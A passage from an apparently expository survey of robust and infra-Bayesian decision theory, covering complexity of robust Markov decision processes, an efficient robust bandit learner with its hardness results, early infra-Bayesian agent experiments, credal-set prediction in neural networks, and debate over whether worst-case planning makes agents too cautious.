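This method relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case in one state can occur together with the worst case in every other. Suppose a robot has to cross two corridors, and people crowd into one or the other. It gets through the first with probability q and the second with probability 1.4 − q, where q lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Since q is the same unknown number in both places, the lowest probability of crossing both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The Bellman equation treats the corridors separately and returns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as if both were crowded at once.

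The exact calculation is easy with one shared number, but not with many. The product q(1.4 − q) is lowest at one end of the interval, so only the two ends need to be compared. With n such numbers there can be 2ⁿ combinations of ends, and constraints between the numbers can encode hard combinatorial problems. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that planning is NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities, even convex ones, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. A designer may therefore have to choose between a rectangular model that is too pessimistic and an accurate one that is too hard to solve.

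An *s-rectangular* set is an intermediate option. Nature chooses separately for each state, but must choose the distributions for all of that state's actions together, before the agent acts. Randomising can then help, as with the earlier coin flip between two bets on an uncertain event. Robust value iteration still works for convex sets of this kind.

Exact answers are harder to guarantee than approximate ones. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied whether some policy guarantees at least a given value. Pérez takes as input the inequalities that define each credal set, whereas some earlier results assumed a list of the set's corners, which can be exponentially longer. If nature chooses separately for each state and action, a known policy's exact worst-case value takes polynomial time to compute, and so does the best policy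 if γ is fixed. If γ is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for the best policy would also solve *parity games*, a class of infinite games on graphs for which no such algorithm was known when Pérez wrote. Ordinary Markov decision processes don't have this limitation, because a single linear program solves them for any γ. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez proves only that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a policy with the required guarantee exists.

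Rectangularity also helps less if the agent uses the minimax regret rule. Under this rule, the agent compares its policy with the best policy for whichever transition probabilities turn out to be true, and minimises the largest shortfall. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this minimisation is NP-hard even if nature chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The same transition probabilities determine both values in the comparison, so the agent cannot find the worst case state by state.

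### A polynomial-time learner

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published a polynomial-time learner for a special case of the linear robust bandits that Kosoy had studied earlier. Arms x and outcomes y are points in two balls, and the reward is linear, a·x + b·y. A hypothesis allows exactly those mean outcomes y in the ball that satisfy

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0,$$

where the learner knows neither the matrices B and C nor the vector d. The learner counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem, and its regret is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times a fixed power of T below 1. Without that limit on regret, the definition would mean little. A learner could postpone an exponentially long calculation until so many rounds had passed that its running time was polynomial in T.

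Kosoy's earlier algorithm tracks the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, while the new one tracks the outcomes that have been shown to be possible. Suppose the outcomes lie in a disc of radius 1, the reward is the second coordinate, and some arm is known to allow mean outcomes of (0.3, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.5). Every point on the line through them also satisfies the equations, so nature could choose (0.3, −0.95), near the edge of the disc, although the lowest reward so far is −0.2. The same reasoning works across arms, because the vectors (1, x, y) for all permitted pairs of arm and mean outcome lie in one linear subspace. Each new direction that the learner discovers therefore provides information about other arms too.

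The learner sees random outcomes rather than exact means, so it can't add a whole direction with certainty. It instead keeps an *ellipsoid* of vectors w that satisfy

$$w^\top V^{-1} w \le 1,$$

where V is a matrix that grows as evidence arrives. The simpler version of the algorithm divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and works as follows:

1. For each arm x, treat an outcome y as possible if (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid.
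2. If some arm has no possible outcome, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
3. Play the chosen arm for the whole block and compute the average outcome ȳ.
4. If w = (1, x, ȳ) lies outside the ellipsoid, add wwᵀ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid in that direction.

The choice of arm is optimistic because the ellipsoid may still lack some bad outcomes, so the estimated worst case is, up to noise, at least as good as the true one. If the average outcome stays inside the ellipsoid, the average reward is at least the estimate for that arm, and the block costs only about √n in regret. If it falls outside, the block may cost up to the order of n, but the ellipsoid's volume grows by a constant factor, which can happen only about log n times. Ignoring logarithms, the total is

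$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is of order T^(2/3) when n is about T^(2/3).

The hard step to compute is the choice of arm, which maximises over arms a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. For a fixed arm, the minimum is over the outcomes that belong to both the ball and the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak give each of these two sets its own copy of the outcome and use a vector z to penalise differences between the copies. Every z yields a lower bound on the minimum, and by convex duality the best of these bounds equals it. The estimated worst-case reward of arm x is therefore

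$$a^\top x + \sup_z \Big[ z_0 + z_X^\top x - \sqrt{z^\top V z} - \lVert b + z_D \rVert \Big],$$

after rescaling both balls to radius 1. The parts z₀, z_X and z_D of z correspond to the three parts of (1, x, y). Both steps are now maximisations, so the learner can search over x and z together.

The combined problem is not convex because it contains the product of z_X and x. But it can be written with nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock's 2016 algorithm solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy.

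### From T^(2/3) to √T

The fixed block length is wasteful. With a million rounds, n is 10,000, so the learner plays its first arm 10,000 times even though the first few outcomes already lie far outside the ellipsoid. The improved version lets the evidence decide when a block ends. It scores each arm by

$$\min_y \big[ r(x,y) + \lambda\, w^\top V^{-1} w \big], \qquad w = (1,x,y),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward and the minimum now runs over every outcome in the ball. Outcomes far outside the ellipsoid incur a large penalty but remain in the calculation. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome after every round. It ends the block after m rounds if m times wᵀV⁻¹w for that average has reached 1, and then adds m·wwᵀ to V. The first block now ends after one round.

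With this rule, a block of m rounds costs at most about λ + m/λ in regret. There are only about log T blocks, and their lengths sum to T, so the total is about

$$\lambda \log T + \frac{T}{\lambda}.$$

Setting λ to √T gives regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for ordinary linear bandits. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement working from the notes of Kosoy and Pathak, who had proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves.

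The constants in the bound are large. For two-dimensional arms and outcomes, a reward equal to one coordinate of the outcome, and the most favourable geometry, the full formula with λ = √T takes more than a hundred billion rounds to fall below the largest possible loss. The learner may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not show that it learns quickly in practice.

### How small changes make learning hard

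Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slight generalisations of this problem have no efficient learner unless P equals NP. For learners that randomise, the condition is that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which theorists also consider unlikely. Most of the proofs first show that planning is hard. An efficient learner could be used to plan for a known hypothesis by simulating it against the worst outcomes that the hypothesis allows, then picking the arm it chose in a random round. Because the learner has low regret, this arm is probably close to optimal. Learning is therefore at least as hard as planning whenever those worst outcomes are easy to compute.

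One generalisation replaces the ball of arms with a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The proof uses a cube and the problem MAX-CUT, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. An arm assigns each point a number between −1 and 1. For each edge, the hypothesis fixes one outcome coordinate in proportion to the difference between the numbers at the edge's two ends. It leaves one more coordinate, the reward, open. The whole outcome must stay inside a ball, so larger differences leave nature less room to lower the reward. The best arm is a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1, and these values divide the points into the two groups of a maximum cut. For a triangle, an arm that separates one point from the other two cuts two edges and guarantees a reward of about −0.972, while an arm that cuts no edges guarantees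 only −1.

A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but more than a million corners. By contrast, a simplex has only one more corner than it has dimensions. If the set of arms is a simplex, the learner can treat the corners as separate arms and use a standard adversarial bandit algorithm.

Planning is NP-hard when the outcomes form a simplex, even if the arms form a ball, again by a reduction from MAX-CUT. This result is more troubling because a simplex is the natural representation of finitely many outcomes. The efficient learner therefore does not extend to general linear hypotheses about the probabilities of finitely many outcomes.

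A third generalisation lets the coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm, so the equations contain products of arm, outcome and hypothesis. Kosoy's original setting allows such *trilinear* constraints. In the hard instances, each arm has only one possible mean outcome, so nature has no influence on the expected reward. The reward is a cubic function of the arm, and finding its maximum gives the size of the largest clique in a graph. The difficulty comes from the optimisation and would remain without any imprecision.

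These results all concern worst cases, and typical problems may be easier. But a fast planner would not be enough to make learning easy. In Kosoy and Pathak's last example, each arm and each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k points out of n. Each outcome assigns a number to every pair of points, and the reward is the average over the pairs in the learner's chosen group. Under the hypothesis for a group U, every pair within U has an expected value of 1, while other pairs may have any value from 0 to 1. Planning is trivial because the best arm for U is U itself.

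Now suppose nature picks a graph and always gives its edges the value 1 and all other pairs 0. Every clique of k points then corresponds to a true hypothesis that guarantees a reward of 1. The first outcome reveals the whole graph, but the learner still has to find a clique in it, and 100 points contain about 17 trillion groups of 10. A group of 10 that isn't a clique earns at least 1/45 less per round than one that is, so a learner with low regret would soon find a clique if one exists. Finding cliques is NP-hard.

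Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether some natural set of additional subroutines would make learning efficient. Appel and Kosoy ask whether a polynomial-time learner for robust Markov decision processes can achieve regret of order √T, which would improve on the T^(2/3) rate of Tian and colleagues.

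## What have implemented systems shown?

The first infra-Bayesian agent, which Aryal and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids most of this computation because it handles only very small problems. Other researchers have trained neural networks whose predictions are credal sets. These networks are much larger but use little of the theory of robust hypotheses.

### The first infra-Bayesian agent

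The agent stores its belief as a finite list of a-measures, which are the belief's extreme points. For example, if an arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent stores only the a-measures for 0.4 and 0.8. It can combine several beliefs in a weighted mixture, as a Bayesian would, or pool their a-measures without weights and plan for the worst one.

In each round, the agent computes the lowest expected reward of every policy on a list and follows the policy for which this value is highest. Because the rounds of a bandit are independent, the agent can update its belief by counting how often it has pulled each arm and how often that arm gave a reward. The program has no compact way to represent distributions over whole histories, which tasks with several steps would need. The experiments therefore don't test whether the infra-Bayesian update keeps an agent following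 its plan partway through a task.

As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure with the same hypotheses and uniform prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent. With matched random seeds, the two agents behaved identically in four two-armed bandits, as the theory predicts.

In another bandit, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities every round, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 per round compared with playing arm 1. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 per round compared with playing arm 2. But each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one combination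 of endpoints of the two ranges, and Aryal and colleagues note that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

Newcomb's problem tests whether the agent can handle an environment that responds to its policy. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent picked the best policy at every accuracy because it compares whole policies rather than single actions. However, it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty.

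### The trap bandit

The last experiment tests a setting in which caution can help. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents don't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, and either choose greedily or use Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent has the same prior over the arms but no probability for the type of world, so it judges each arm by the worse of the two types. Regret is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

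| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
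| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regret figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trap had a 1% chance of going off per pull, for an average loss of 9.6 per pull. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior therefore pulled the trapped arm about 64 times in the median run. With the right prior, it did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

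The result depends on the wrong prior that Aryal and colleagues chose for the Bayesian agent. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm pays better, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10x, where x is its probability that the world is risky. The other arm is worth 0.3, so the agent prefers the better-paying arm only if x is below 0.04. A Bayesian agent that gave safe and risky worlds equal probability would also avoid the trap.

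In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means it played the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It learned which arm paid better and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. The loss of 0.4 per round never shrinks, so regret grows linearly. This is partly because the agent pools safe and risky worlds into one belief and always judges its choices by the worse type. Kosoy's algorithm for robust bandits is optimistic between hypotheses. If safe and risky worlds were separate hypotheses, it would try the better-paying arm and abandon it only when the results ruled out a safe world, which in a risky world could take a catastrophe.

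### Learning from several data sets

Most other implemented systems make predictions instead of choosing actions in an environment. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard error bounds for prediction to a learner with several training sets, each from a different distribution, such as patient records from different hospitals. The learner builds a credal set from these training sets, then receives n new examples from one distribution in that set and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on those examples.

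Suppose the learner has a finite class 𝓗 of classifiers, one of which makes no errors under the new distribution. The classical theory then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen classifier's error rate is at most

$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 1,000 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1%. Caprio and colleagues tighten it by counting, roughly, only the classifiers that make errors under at least one corner of the credal set. If there are 100 such classifiers, the bound falls to about 0.8%. The wider the credal set, the fewer classifiers they can exclude.

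If the classifier is then applied to data from a different distribution in the same set, the bound increases by the set's diameter, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members assign to the same event. A diameter of 0.2 adds 20 percentage points to the original 1%. Further theorems cover infinite classes and classes in which every classifier makes some errors.

All these results measure only whether each prediction is right or wrong, and assume that the credal set contains the true distribution. That assumption can fail under one of the suggested constructions, which uses the lowest non-zero frequency of each outcome as its lower probability. In an example by Caprio and colleagues, one data set has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another has six 5s and two 6s. The construction gives 4 a probability of at least one third, although 4 never occurs in the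 second data set, so the credal set excludes the frequencies observed in that data set. Caprio and colleagues left a guarantee that the set contains the truth to future work, and tested their bounds only on synthetic data.

### Do networks' credal sets contain the truth?

An image classifier normally gives one probability per label. A common way to get a credal set is to train about ten networks and take the lowest and highest probability they give each label. *Coverage* is the share of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution, and *efficiency* is higher when the sets are smaller.

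The true distribution is rarely available for such a test, as *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) notes, so researchers use human votes in its place. The CIFAR-10H data set has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each pair of sentences. The vote shares only approximate the true distribution, since 51 votes are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.5% from zero.

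*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports that higher coverage required larger credal sets on CIFAR-10H. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) reports that several methods based on multiple networks reached only low coverage on ChaosNLI. The method it proposes needs a single trained network. It raises or lowers the network's score for one label, by the same amount on every input, until the likelihood of the training data falls to a fraction α of its maximum. The label's probabilities at the two extremes are the ends of its interval. The user has to choose α, and a smaller value gives larger sets and higher coverage.

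The method needs only a model's output scores, so it works on large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. A weakness is that the shift in scores does not depend on whether an input resembles the training data. In a later test, the method was worse than sets from ten networks at recognising images from other data sets.

Invalid credal sets cause problems for systems that rely on them. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which a system listed possible labels for each input and had to include the right one with a target probability. When the system used credal sets from several networks without calibration, it missed the target on all three data sets. Calibrating it on human vote shares solved the problem, but using ordinary single labels helped only partly.

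Most applications have no vote shares to calibrate on. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) therefore tests the weaker property that some mixture of the networks gives probabilities matching observed frequencies. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) builds a credal set around a small model's prediction and uses a larger model to set its width. The larger model stands in for the truth, so any errors it makes carry over to the credal set.

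### Avoiding the worst losses

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026), tested whether credal sets help a system avoid rare but severe mistakes. They measured these mistakes with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. CVaR is a coherent upper prevision. It equals the highest expected loss over all distributions that raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 1/τ.

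Their method builds a separate credal set for each input. It compares the trained network's internal representation of the input with those of the training examples and adds up the similarities to get a total e. The credal set contains every distribution p that satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e},$$

where p̂ gives each label its similarity-weighted share and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p̂. If all the similar examples have the same label, that label's lowest probability is α^(1/e). With α = 0.95, this is 0.995 when e is 10 but only 0.60 when e is 0.1, so unfamiliar inputs get wide sets.

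The system then minimises the highest expected loss over the credal set, ignoring losses below a threshold that it tunes on held-out data. Löhr and colleagues compared the credal sets with those from six other methods, and compared the complete system with two methods that train a network to reduce CVaR directly.

With a network trained on photographs of blood cells, the proposed method was more uncertain about a breast scan than about a blood cell 98% of the time. For each of the other methods, this figure was at most 10%, so they were usually more confident about the unfamiliar images. On increasingly corrupted images of tissue, the complete system matched or beat competing methods on CVaR at every level of corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

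In a simulated hospital, patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis, and the system can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a patient with sepsis home carries a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one to intensive care a loss of 8. The training data include only 6 of 120 patients with an unusual form of sepsis. Compared with a standard classifier, the credal system reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. The same decision rule with credal sets from ten networks roughly tripled the average loss, because it admitted nearly everyone to intensive care. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the ten-network version had a slightly lower CVaR than the credal system, 6.36 against 6.49.

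Löhr and colleagues also tested planning from recorded data. A car can take a short road with three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour. The short road earns 20.4 on average but ends in a crash on 27% of drives, while the detour always earns 14. After one crash-free pass through a hazardous square, the credal agent allows for a crash probability there of up to 85%, and after twenty, up to 9%. It took the detour every time and never crashed. An agent with the same aversion to risk but a single probability estimate drove into the hazard if its records showed no crashes there. The detour looked safe to the credal agent only because the data included 1,000 passes through each detour square. Even so, the agent's worst-case crash probability for the whole detour was 4.6%.

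### From small hypothesis classes to large models

The infra-Bayesian agent stores a list of hypotheses written by people. A neural network's hypothesis class is every possible setting of its weights. Training usually finds one setting, or about ten, and an additional calculation on the outputs produces the credal set. This set describes the learner's uncertainty about one input. It doesn't describe how an environment might respond to a series of actions, as a robust hypothesis is meant to.

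When a neural network produces a credal set, the lowest expected values over that set are still coherent, and a system can still apply the maxmin rule to the set. The regret bounds, however, assume that the hypothesis class contains a true robust hypothesis and that the learner keeps track of the whole class. Appel and Kosoy's bound is informative only if the number of rounds T is larger than their market's error limit β, which is of order D log T for D parameters. For a network with a billion independent weights, that means more than a billion rounds, even if someone could run the market.

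Language models add the problem of how to represent the sets, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trained networks to predict belief functions, which can assign mass to sets of labels as well as to single labels. Ten labels already form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the networks use only a selection of them. Chau and colleagues report that established measures of uncertainty for credal sets often fail when there are many classes.

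Manchingal also adapted the method to the language model Llama 2. The adapted model predicts a belief function for each token, converts it to a single distribution and samples the next token from that distribution. The credal set thus measures the model's uncertainty, but the model doesn't apply a cautious decision rule to it when choosing text.

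## Are agents that plan for the worst case too cautious?

In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, in safe worlds as well as risky ones. Critics of maxmin expect such behaviour to be typical, and some experiments support them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) mentions a 1994 learning method by Heger that maximised the worst-case return, and notes that Gaskett found in 2003 experiments that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett tried a milder version, in which the agent assumes that at each later step it will take the worst available action with some fixed probability and the best one otherwise.

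### What the critics object to

In the open world, an agent's credal set must be wide to contain the true distribution. But for almost any action, a wide set includes some distribution under which it ends badly. Driving to work could end in a crash, and staying at home could end in a fire. If the set puts no limit on either risk, both options have terrible lower previsions, and the agent picks the one whose worst case is slightly less bad, however well the other usually turns out.

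Maxmin also judges an option only by its lowest expected value. Suppose one option's expected value ranges from 0 to 100 across the credal set, while another option is worth exactly 1. A maxmin agent chooses the second option, even if the first option's expected value is below 1 in only a tiny part of the set.

The third complaint is that a cautious agent may never gather the evidence that would make it less cautious. A participant in the online discussion *is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning* asks whether this could happen to an agent that is unsure what humans want. Such an agent might see no point in finding out, because it assumes that it will always face the worst environment, so learning more could lower the best case but never raise the worst.

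An agent that plans for the worst case over a single credal set can be too cautious, as a small example shows. The agent has 100 rounds and two arms. The familiar arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The new arm gives either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and the credal set includes both possibilities. An agent that never tries the new arm earns 50. An agent that tries it once and then keeps the better arm earns 100 if the new arm is good and 49.5 if it is bad. Trying the new arm lowers the worst case from 50 to 49.5, so a maxmin agent never tries it and gives up a possible gain of 50 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5.

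### How much depends on the size of the set

The contamination set lets us quantify the first complaint. A gamble's nominal value is its expected value under the agent's best estimate, p₀. Its lower prevision is (1 − ε) times that nominal value plus ε times its lowest payoff. Suppose an action pays 1 in every outcome with positive probability under p₀, and −1,000 in a disaster with probability zero under p₀. Doing nothing pays 0. The lower prevision of acting is (1 − ε) − 1,000ε = 1 − 1,001ε, so the agent acts only if ε is below 1/1,001.

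| ε | Lower prevision of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | act |
| 0.0005 | 0.50 | act |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | do nothing |
| 0.01 | −9.01 | do nothing |
| 0.1 | −99.1 | do nothing |

More generally, if an action is nominally worth g and can lose L at worst, the agent acts only if ε is below g/(g + L). If the possible loss is a million, the agent must be about 99.9999% sure of its model to accept a nominal gain of 1. Even a seemingly modest ε of 0.01 rules out the action, since it is about 10,000 times the threshold.

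Evidence helps only slowly when the probability in question is this small. If the disaster has a fixed chance per attempt, it takes about 3,000 attempts without one to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1/1,001. If the chance can change, no number of safe attempts is enough, because the chance may be higher on later attempts.

A Bayesian who gives the disaster a probability of ε is just as cautious, computing the same value for the action and making the same choice. The Bayesian and the maxmin agent differ when several actions have different disasters. If there are two such actions, each paying 1 in the other's disaster, and ε is 0.0015, a maxmin agent assigns the full 0.0015 to each action's disaster, values both actions at −0.50 and does nothing. A Bayesian has to divide the 0.0015 between the two disasters. At least one disaster then has a probability of at most 0.00075,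 which makes the corresponding action worth at least 0.25, so no single prior justifies refusing both. The maxmin agent can recover the 0.25 by choosing between the two actions at random, but only if the worst case cannot depend on which action is drawn.

The same calculation shows that a bad worst case doesn't affect the agent's choice if it is equally bad for every action. It changes every lower prevision by the same amount, so the agent ranks its actions by their nominal values. The agent can therefore ignore a meteor that might strike whatever it does. If saying goodbye would make the worst case better by 1 but lower the nominal value by 10, the agent would say goodbye only when ε exceeds 10/11. A vacuous set, where ε is 1, produces the behaviour that critics ridicule, but a small ε does not. The serious difficulty arises when some actions have much worse downsides than their alternatives,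 because the agent's choice then depends almost entirely on ε.

### Learned constraints

Defenders of robust hypotheses answer that the agent doesn't have to keep a wide set of probability distributions. Some of its hypotheses can put an upper bound on the probability of a stroke or a crash, and once the agent has learned such a bound, it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. This answer works for risks that the agent can learn about from data without too much harm. It doesn't work for disasters that the agent could survive at most once, because the agent would have to take the risk thousands of times to learn that it is small. The answer also fails if the initial set is so wide that evidence doesn't narrow it, a problem called belief inertia.

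Learned constraints can also be too weak to guarantee anything. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but has no model of the weather or of coins in its pocket. It expects the worst from everything it can't model. When the rain stops and it finds a coin, its hypotheses can't explain either event, and it no longer has a reason to avoid touching the stove.

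A numerical example shows how a regret bound permits this. Suppose the only useful true hypothesis is that touching the stove adds 1 to the day's loss, while other events add anything from 0 to 3. The best policy never touches the stove and may still lose 3 a day. An agent that touches the stove every evening when the day's other losses total 2 or less also never loses more than 3 a day, so it has no maximin regret. This agent is reckless rather than too cautious, because its benchmark is so pessimistic that it can make mistakes on a lucky day without incurring regret.

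One possible repair is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from unmodelled events, but it is difficult to choose the period for that average. If those events cause an average loss of at most 1 a day, an agent that burns its hand daily can lose more than the benchmark and incur regret. But in a world where runs of good and bad days keep getting longer, losses eventually exceed any limit on the average over a fixed number of days. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on its discount factor γ, which the definition of learnability does not allow. If it did, one hypothesis could be that the stove burns the agent for half its expected life and turns things to gold afterwards. The agent could test this only by keeping its hand on the stove for half its life.

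A commenter replies that touching the stove may be exploration, and that chemists once looked just as foolish. The author answers that the agent has already finished exploring the stove, and that it is odd for the weather to make the agent disregard what it learned. The commenter then concedes that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but expects a natural algorithm, such as one based on upper confidence bounds, to do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

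The same commenter looks for a stricter requirement than low regret, under which the agent's policy would have to approach one that stays optimal when a little noise enters the environment. But if one true hypothesis is more detailed than another, there may be no policy that is optimal for both, so the commenter drops the requirement in that form. The discussion ends with the suggestion that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never be certain that the stove always burns, and so must keep touching it occasionally. The objection therefore still applies to the regret bounds, though perhaps not to the algorithms people would actually write.

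### Optimism between hypotheses

Treating "the new arm is good" and "the new arm is bad" as separate hypotheses, instead of parts of one credal set, fixes the problem in the 100-round example. A learner with low regret under both hypotheses has to try the new arm. Never trying it gives a regret of 50 if the arm is good, while trying it once gives a regret of only 0.5 if it is bad. Kosoy's algorithm for robust bandits is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it tries the arm. An agent with a prior over the two hypotheses also tries it if the good one has a weight above about 1%.

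Whether the agent explores therefore depends on how its designer divides up the uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues gave each arm of a bandit a range of reward probabilities, which puts all the uncertainty within one hypothesis. They note that their agent would never switch to the arm with the lower guarantee, even if that arm kept giving higher rewards. They call this correct, since an adversary could make the arm look attractive and then lower its reward. That is right if the designer has no idea how the rewards arise. But if the designer thinks steady rewards are at all likely, leaving them out as a separate hypothesis prevents the agent from learning something it otherwise could.

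Optimism stops being a remedy when harm is irreversible. Suppose the new arm, if bad, destroys the familiar one, so the agent earns nothing from then on. Trying it at the start then gives a regret of 50 in the bad case, and never trying it gives a regret of 50 in the good case. As with heaven and hell, no policy does well in both cases, and every policy has a regret of at least 25 in one of them. An agent with a prior tries the new arm only if the prior gives the good case a weight above one half. An optimistic learner handles such traps worse than a cautious one, because it immediately tries the arm that might destroy its earnings.

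### Low regret in a friendly world

The remaining defence is that an agent that plans for the worst case can still earn more than the worst-case reward. If the environment is not adversarial and some true hypothesis in the class describes its regularities, a learner with low regret uses them to earn more.

How useful this guarantee is depends on the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy suggest applying the theory to an AI system that manages a share portfolio, where some prices move for unpredictable reasons and other traders may learn from the system's behaviour and exploit it. If the true hypotheses do not constrain future prices, the best worst-case value is the return on cash. A system that holds cash forever then has no regret, even if the market doubles. Adding a true hypothesis that a broad index returns at least 3% a year on average would raise the benchmark to 3%. But nobody knows that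 such a hypothesis is true, and if the real figure is 2.9%, the guarantee for that hypothesis no longer applies.

The benchmark is the worst-case value because it can be guaranteed. Whenever the hypothesis is true, some policy earns at least that much. The same theory could be written with the best-case value, but reaching that value may depend on favorable conditions that the agent can't control.

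### Softer decision rules

Several decision rules use more of the credal set than its worst member. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested weighting the worst case against the best. With a weight α on the lowest expected value, the agent values f at

$$\alpha\,\underline{P}(f) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{P}(f).$$

In Peden and colleagues' simulated coin test, the optimistic agents used this rule with α = 1/4. For the action that pays 1 or −1,000, the upper prevision is 1, so the rule gives 1 − 1,001αε. With α = 1/2, the agent acts if ε is below about 0.002, twice the earlier limit. Lowering α here has the same effect as lowering ε.

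The Hurwicz rule gives up coherence. Take an agent that knows nothing about which of three outcomes will occur and uses α = 1/2. It values a ticket on each outcome at 0.5, halfway between the ticket's lowest payoff of 0 and its highest of 1. If it buys all three tickets, one at a time, for 0.5 each, it pays 1.5 for tickets that together return 1. For any α below 1, the same kind of sure loss occurs when the credal set is vacuous and there are enough outcomes.

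The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best option. It is a rule for choosing, whereas maximin regret measures how well a learner does. In the disaster example, doing nothing has a worst-case regret of 1, which occurs if p₀ is right. Acting has a regret of at most 1,001ε − 1, so the agent acts if ε is below 2/1,001, the same limit as for Hurwicz with α = 1/2. In the example with 100 rounds, trying the new arm once has a worst-case regret of 0.5 and never trying it has a worst-case regret of 50, so this agent explores.

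Its weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between two others. In the table, an agent knows nothing about which of two states is true.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 9 | – | 8 |

An agent that uses minimax regret can prefer X to Y, then switch to Y once Z is available. Minimax regret is also NP-hard to apply in robust Markov decision processes where maxmin is easy.

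*Smooth ambiguity*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, replaces the minimum with a cautious average. The agent has a prior μ over the distributions in the set and a concave function φ, and it ranks options by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mu}\big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_p[f]\big)\big].$$

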